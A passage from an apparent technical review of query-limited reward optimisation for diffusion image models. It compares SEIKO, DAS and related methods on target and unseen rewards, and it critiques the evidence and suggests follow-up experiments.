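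The same regret bound holds without the second penalty, because the same argument applies when each p_i maximises the optimistic estimate minus only the first penalty. The bound would therefore also cover this version of DAS if its sampling were exact, but with four candidates the sampling is only approximate.

### Two gaps between the surrogate and human preference

A surrogate gives the optimiser a second set of errors to exploit, because it differs from the reward, which already differs from what people want. Without the bonus, the surrogate is s = r + e_s, where r = q + e_r is the reward and q is true quality. If q and the two errors are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1, the covariance identity implies that optimising s raises r by 2 and s by 3 for each unit of improvement in q. At a given KL divergence, optimising s instead of r reduces the improvement in q by 18%. If the errors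 depend on quality, optimisation can also lower q.

Further queries can correct the surrogate's errors but not the reward's own. If the surrogate overrates images with blurred backgrounds, the next batch will contain many of them, the reward will score them low, and refitting the surrogate to those scores will reduce the error. If the reward itself overrates glitched images, querying it on them returns high scores, and the surrogate learns to favour them too.

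A small query budget may therefore offer some accidental protection. In the earlier example, a first batch of 100 images may well contain no glitched ones, and a surrogate fitted to that batch could not learn that the reward overrates them. More queries would then help the surrogate predict the reward more accurately but make it less reliable for judging quality. However, this protection is far from certain, because the surrogate may have its own errors that favour bad images.

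Researchers can tell the two gaps apart by recording three averages for each new batch: the surrogate's predictions before it is refitted, the queried scores, and the scores on an unseen reward. If the predictions rise while the queried scores stall, the optimiser is exploiting the surrogate. If both rise while the unseen score falls, the queried and unseen rewards have diverged, for any of the reasons discussed earlier. Comparing predictions with queried scores needs no extra queries, because the loop already scores those images.

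### When to penalise uncertainty instead

A bonus for uncertainty makes sense only while queries remain. If an uncertain image turns out to be bad, the mistake uses one query, and the image's score improves the surrogate. After the last update, such a mistake can no longer be corrected. However, as written, both SEIKO and the online version of DAS keep the bonus in the final distribution.

In offline optimisation, the data are fixed and the reward cannot be queried again. A cautious optimiser can subtract the uncertainty from the prediction. In the example above, this gives 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 for the painted picture and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 for the photograph, so the optimiser chooses the painted picture. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) estimates uncertainty with a diffusion model that predicts a distribution of possible scores for each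 design, so that the search can take risk into account. GARDO is similarly cautious, applying its KL penalty to images whose target reward looks untrustworthy.

A developer can use a bonus to choose which images to query the reward on and a penalty to choose which images users receive.

### Other ways to spend the queries

Several other methods also learn from the scores they collect. In *Fast Direct*, Tan, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use a Gaussian process as a surrogate, which predicts an image's score mainly from the scores of similar images. From each generated image, they take one gradient step on the surrogate to get a slightly better target image. They then shift the noise used at every denoising step towards that target, rescale the noise to its original length and generate the image again. The target can be noisy, but the denoising model still turns the adjusted noise into a clean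 image. The method adds no bonus to the surrogate's prediction and doesn't change the denoising model's weights. For the image tasks, the reward comes from Google's Gemini 1.5, which they query as a black box.

*High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) also combines a Gaussian process with a fixed diffusion model, but refits the surrogate after every query. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) keeps SEIKO's surrogate and bonus but fine-tunes the model differently.

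A person can also answer the queries. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects human feedback during training, because existing reward models need large datasets that may be costly or hard to collect. It uses the feedback to learn a representation of the images, which converts simple judgements into a continuous reward for DDPO. It also starts new images from noise that previously led to pictures the person liked. Because the reward comes from the person's own judgements, most of the gap between the reward and that person's preferences disappears, though the learned reward can still misjudge images the person hasn't seen.

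Direct search queries the reward itself instead of a surrogate. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms*, Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2025) search for the initial noise that leads to the highest-scoring image. Their genetic algorithm generates and scores an image from each of several noise vectors, then recombines and mutates the best vectors. Their evolution strategies instead maintain a distribution over noise vectors and shift it towards those that score well. Both methods must keep the noise vectors at a typical length. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a vector of 16,384 random numbers with length close to 128, and much longer or shorter vectors tend to produce poor images. Swapping entries between typical vectors roughly preserves their length, and so does rotating a vector.

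*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* adjusts the noise added throughout sampling. Tan and colleagues explain that, for black-box rewards, it estimates a gradient from reward scores, and each run produces only one image. The simplest form of trust-region search tries noise vectors near the best one found so far and widens or narrows the search area depending on whether the scores improve.

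Direct search uses no surrogate, so it can exploit only the reward's own errors. Its main drawback is that it must start again for each prompt. Jajal and colleagues use 15 steps for short runs. With 16 candidates per step, one prompt would take 240 queries, so a budget of 1,024 would cover only four prompts. A surrogate can guide any number of later images without further queries, but its predictions become less reliable the more the new prompts differ from those in its training data.

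## What does optimisation with few queries reveal about unseen rewards?

When Kim and colleagues gave SEIKO and DAS only 1,024 reward queries each, the two methods reached nearly the same target score but differed greatly on unseen rewards. This result is a good reason to test query-limited methods on unseen rewards. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the query limit, because fine-tuning and DAS differ in the same way when queries are unlimited.

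### The 1,024-query experiment

Kim and colleagues optimised Stable Diffusion 1.5, treating the aesthetic predictor as a black box. SEIKO used AlignProp with a KL penalty to fine-tune the model on a surrogate built on CLIP vectors. DAS used the same kind of surrogate but sampled at α = 0.005 without changing the model's weights. Each method had one version with a UCB uncertainty bonus and one with a bootstrap bonus.

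| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Mean LPIPS distance | Truncated CLIP entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 38.5 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 41.1 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | −1.01 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 40.4 |
| DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 40.6 |

A developer who saw only the aesthetic scores would choose SEIKO-UCB. Its aesthetic score is 0.11 higher than DAS-UCB's, but its ImageReward is 1.56 lower. Between the bootstrap versions, DAS is ahead by 0.22 on aesthetic score and by 2.28 on ImageReward. These ImageReward gaps are very large. Kim and colleagues found that SDXL scored only 0.41 higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The HPSv2 scores are given to only two decimal places, so the gap could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04. Even 0.02 is more than twice the difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and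 SDXL on the HPSv2 benchmark.

SEIKO's images are clearly less diverse than those of DAS by mean LPIPS distance, but the bootstrap versions of the two methods score almost the same on the other diversity measure, truncated CLIP entropy (TCE), at 40.4 and 40.6. SEIKO may have kept drawing different animals, which would keep TCE up, but made them look alike, which would lower the LPIPS distance. The sample pictures partly fit this explanation. SEIKO distorted the animals' features, while the DAS images stayed closer to what the base model draws.

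Kim and colleagues give no error bars for this experiment. If SEIKO's runs vary as much as DDPO's did in Lee and colleagues' comparison, where ImageReward had a standard deviation of 1.01, a gap of 1.56 between two single runs could be largely due to chance. That is less likely because both SEIKO versions scored below zero and both DAS versions scored about 1.26. The difference between the two SEIKO versions is too uncertain to show that bootstrap bonuses harm unseen scores.

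### Which baseline?

Kim and colleagues claim that, with few reward queries, existing methods lower scores on unseen rewards, whereas DAS raises the base model's scores by up to 20% on both target and unseen rewards. Checking either claim requires the base model's scores, which the comparison doesn't include.

Using a baseline from another experiment is risky because ImageReward scores depend heavily on the prompts. In *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026) reported a score of −0.16 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts about things such as counting and composition. The same model scored 0.41 on the HPSv2 prompts that Kim and colleagues used in another experiment, and 0.90 in Lee and colleagues' aesthetic experiment. SEIKO-UCB is below all three figures and DAS-UCB is above all three, so the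 direction of the first claim is probably right. But the size of SEIKO-UCB's loss ranges from 0.15 against the lowest baseline to 1.21 against the highest.

Lee and colleagues' figure is the most relevant of the three because they also optimised Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the aesthetic score. Compared with their baseline, DAS-UCB scored 0.35 higher on ImageReward and SEIKO-Bootstrap scored 1.91 lower.

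The 20% figure is harder to reconstruct. For the aesthetic score, it implies a base model at about 5.6, which is plausible because Lee and colleagues measured 5.40. For HPSv2, a 20% rise to 0.28 would have to start from about 0.23, but the lowest mark on the HPSv2 axis is 0.245 in Kim and colleagues' plot of the unrestricted aesthetic runs, which includes the base model. For ImageReward, a percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. "Up to" allows smaller gains on some rewards, but there is little reason to expect every unseen score to improve by close to 20%.

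A separate test on animal prompts provides a baseline for diversity. In it, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a TCE of 39.8 and a mean LPIPS distance of 0.66. If both tests used the same prompts, DAS kept all of the base model's LPIPS diversity and SEIKO lost about a quarter of it. SEIKO-Bootstrap had the worst ImageReward of the four, but TCE alone would not have shown this, because its TCE was slightly above the base model's.

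### Did varied samples produce a better surrogate?

Kim and colleagues argue that DAS produces more varied samples and so explores more kinds of image, which makes the surrogate more robust and prevents overoptimisation. They also point out that DAS can update the surrogate more often because it doesn't need to fine-tune the model after each refit. But they don't report how accurately either method's surrogate predicted the aesthetic score, so the central step of their explanation, that wider exploration makes the surrogate more robust, is untested.

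A better surrogate should mainly improve the target aesthetic score, because that is all it predicts. Even a perfect surrogate would not necessarily keep ImageReward high. In the unrestricted experiments, DDPO and AlignProp optimised the true aesthetic score and still ended with low ImageReward, while DAS kept it high. The choice of optimiser can therefore produce a gap like the one in the table even if the surrogates are equally good.

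The target scores aren't evidence that SEIKO had a much worse surrogate, either. SEIKO-UCB has the highest aesthetic score of the four, although a stronger optimiser could make up for a poorer surrogate.

Uehara and colleagues' experiments give better support for the first half of the explanation. Their non-adaptive baseline queried the reward only on images from the base model, fitted one surrogate and fine-tuned on it. Their greedy baseline collected images from its own updated model but used neither an uncertainty bonus nor a KL penalty. With 15,360 queries each, the non-adaptive baseline reached an aesthetic score of 7.22 and the greedy one 6.24. On a molecule task with 10,000 queries, the non-adaptive baseline also scored higher on drug-likeness (0.82 against 0.72), and its molecules were more diverse (0.85 against 0.74). On proteins, with 2,000 queries, the two were nearly level.

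So a method that narrows its own data can do worse than one that never updates its data. This is consistent with varied samples making better surrogates. But the greedy baseline could also exploit its surrogate's errors more easily because it had no KL penalty, so the data may not be the only cause. These results are also all for target rewards, so they don't show whether a better surrogate would have protected the ImageReward score.

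### An easy reward to imitate

The aesthetic predictor is a convenient stand-in for a reward that can be queried only a few times, but it may be too easy to learn from a few scores. Uehara and colleagues describe it as a "linear MLP" on CLIP vectors, where an MLP is a network of fully connected layers. If all the layers are linear, the score is a weighted sum of 768 CLIP features plus a constant. Noise-free scores for 769 sufficiently varied images would then be enough to calculate every weight and the constant, and the optimiser was allowed 1,024 queries.

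A surrogate with nonlinear layers won't recover the weights as exactly, and pictures of animals may not vary enough in all 768 directions. Still, the non-adaptive baseline suggests that the predictor is easy to learn. Its surrogate was trained only on base-model images, yet the model it guided reached an average aesthetic score of 7.22, far above the average for those images.

This limits what we can conclude from the 1,024-query experiment about genuinely hidden rewards. A laboratory assay or one person's taste is unlikely to be a simple function of CLIP features. A surrogate for such a reward could make larger errors, and optimisation could then lower scores on unseen rewards in ways that don't occur in this experiment.

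### What else differed between the methods?

SEIKO and DAS differ in more than the variety of their samples. Only SEIKO changes the model's weights and penalises divergence from the previous round's model. DAS uses more computation for each image it returns because it runs a search with four candidates. Any of these differences could affect the ImageReward score.

The two methods may also have been tuned differently. Kim and colleagues list the settings for DAS in this experiment but none for SEIKO. Their usual search for α tries eight values, which would take 8,192 queries at 1,024 per run. They used the same α in their mixed-reward experiment, so they may have carried it over. But with a real assay, every trial run would count towards the query budget, so a method that needs tuning would take more queries than its final run uses.

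### Comparing query budgets

Kim and colleagues didn't vary the number of queries, so their online experiment can't show whether a tighter limit helps or harms unseen scores. Their unrestricted fine-tuning runs used 51,200 images (200 epochs of 256), fifty times the online budget. They plot the results of those runs without giving the numbers, so the table below takes its baseline and unrestricted figures from Lee and colleagues, and its figures for 15,360 queries from Uehara and colleagues. All the experiments optimised Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the aesthetic score.

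| Reward queries | Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | −0.31 |
| 1,024 | DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 1.25 |
| 15,360 | SEIKO-UCB | 8.17 | not given |
| 15,360 | SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.77 | not given |
| No set limit | DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 |
| No set limit | TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 |
| No set limit | DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 |
| No set limit | DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 |

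Fine-tuning through a surrogate may lower scores on unseen rewards more than fine-tuning on the true reward does, because the surrogate adds errors of its own. At an aesthetic score of about 6.8 to 6.9, ImageReward is −0.31 for SEIKO-UCB, compared with 0.27 for DDPO and 0.51 for TDPO, which both used the true reward. DRaFT is a closer match for SEIKO, because both backpropagate through a reward, and it has a higher ImageReward than SEIKO even at a higher aesthetic score.

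However, the evidence for this is weak. DRaFT's ImageReward score has a standard deviation of 0.64 and DDPO's is larger, so a gap of about 0.5 between single scores shows little. The studies may also have used different prompts and settings.

For DAS, there is no sign that using a surrogate lowers unseen scores. Its ImageReward is 1.25 with a surrogate and 1.07 with the true reward. The surrogate run's ImageReward may be higher because that run ended at a lower aesthetic score, so the result isn't evidence that a query limit protects unseen scores either.

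SEIKO-UCB's aesthetic score is 1.29 points higher with 15,360 queries than with 1,024, though the two figures come from different groups. It would be very useful to know how ImageReward changed over that range. It should have fallen again if the larger budget mainly let SEIKO optimise the same flawed target further, but it might have recovered at any given aesthetic score if the extra queries mainly corrected the surrogate.

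### The file-size test

Kim and colleagues also ran DAS-UCB with a reward for smaller JPEG files, using a budget of 4,096 queries and animal names as prompts. This reward should be harder for the surrogate to approximate, because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and captions seldom mention file size. This experiment does include the base model.

| | Base model | DDPO | DAS-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
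| File size in kilobytes (target) | 116 | 84 | 71 |
| CLIPScore | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Truncated CLIP entropy | 39.8 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| Mean LPIPS distance | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

DAS cut the average file size by 39%, compared with 28% for DDPO, so the surrogate was good enough to guide a large improvement in the real target. The file-size experiment is therefore a better test of the surrogate than the aesthetic experiment.

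This is a weaker test of unseen rewards. CLIPScore stayed the same for DDPO as well, so it doesn't separate the two methods. DAS shrank the files mostly by simplifying backgrounds, and a picture of a hedgehog on a plain background still matches the word "hedgehog". People might still find the picture duller, and HPSv2 or ImageReward would be more likely to detect that. The surrogate also works from CLIP vectors, so CLIPScore could miss some of the same flaws. Diversity again depends on the measure, since TCE rose while LPIPS distance fell.

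### Other methods with few queries

Much of the other work on query-limited optimisation measures success by how many queries a method saves. Tan and colleagues report that Fast Direct is 6 to 10 times as query-efficient as the baselines on image tasks, and 11 to 44 times on molecule tasks. They also claim that it generalises to unseen prompts, which is different from generalising to unseen rewards. *HERO* reports needing a quarter of its baseline's human feedback. Uehara and colleagues compare their image models on the aesthetic score alone. Saving queries is useful, but SEIKO-UCB shows that the target score can reveal very little about what the images have lost.

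Schweiger and colleagues' trust-region search uses 400 reward queries per prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised ImageReward from −0.16 to 1.62 in runs that optimised ImageReward, and HPSv2 from 0.246 to 0.322 in separate runs that optimised HPSv2. These results don't show how optimising one reward affects the other. Scoring the images optimised for ImageReward with HPSv2, and vice versa, would have tested this with very little extra work.

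They also found that surrogates added little to their search, because the relation between starting noise and reward is hard to predict from so few examples. In their comparison, Fast Direct reached an ImageReward of 1.35 with 420 queries per prompt, while random search reached 1.44 with 400. A surrogate can still be useful in DAS, because predicting reward from CLIP vectors of finished images is much easier than predicting the effect of changing thousands of noise values.

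Their molecule experiment better shows what happens to qualities outside the target. The search aimed to bring three chemical properties close to chosen values, and the researchers separately measured the percentage of stable molecules. The average distance from the chosen values fell from 1.21 for the base model to 0.39 with trust-region search, while stability fell from 88.3% to 85.7%. OC-Flow, which adjusts the noise by backpropagating from the reward, reduced the distance only to 0.83 and lowered stability to 68.0%. Random search reached a distance of 0.47 with 84.2% stability. Here, too, the loss depended on the search method, and the method that came closest to the chosen values lost little stability.

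On proteins, the same group optimised designability, a reward computed with protein-folding models. For chains of 50 amino acids, trust-region search raised designability from 0.05 to 0.65, but cluster diversity fell from 0.71 to 0.30. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, reached a similar designability (0.62) but a cluster diversity of only 0.19. With chains of 100, trust-region search kept more of the diversity (0.44), which Schweiger and colleagues attribute to the larger number of possible solutions. Diversity isn't an unseen reward, but here too, methods with similar scores on the target reward differed sizeably on another measure.

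### How to isolate the effect of the query limit

The most direct experiment would vary only the number of queries. A researcher could run DAS on one set of prompts with surrogates fitted to 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 scores, and again with the true aesthetic predictor. Running each version at several values of α would give a curve of ImageReward against true aesthetic score. If the curves matched, the query limit would make the aesthetic score harder to raise but wouldn't further lower ImageReward at a given aesthetic score. If the curves for small budgets were lower, errors in the surrogate would be the likely cause. The final images would need to be sampled without the uncertainty bonus, because the bonus would differ between budgets.

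The same comparison is worth running with fine-tuning, because the slight signs of lower scores on unseen rewards come from fine-tuning results. It should include the base model and several random seeds, because ImageReward scores varied so much between DDPO's runs.

To test Kim and colleagues' explanation, a researcher would save the images that SEIKO and DAS each queried, fit one surrogate to each set, and run both optimisers with both surrogates. If varied data protect the ImageReward score, SEIKO's score should improve with the surrogate fitted to DAS's images. If the optimiser matters more, SEIKO's score should stay low with either surrogate. The researcher could also measure each surrogate's accuracy on new images, including heavily optimised ones. The aesthetic predictor can be run without limit, so these extra scores needn't count towards the experiment's query limit.

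A target reward that is harder to approximate would make the results more relevant to real black boxes. ImageReward would be a reasonable choice because it isn't built on CLIP and it depends on the prompt, so a surrogate on CLIP vectors couldn't approximate it as easily. HPSv2 and a few hundred human comparisons could serve as the unseen tests.
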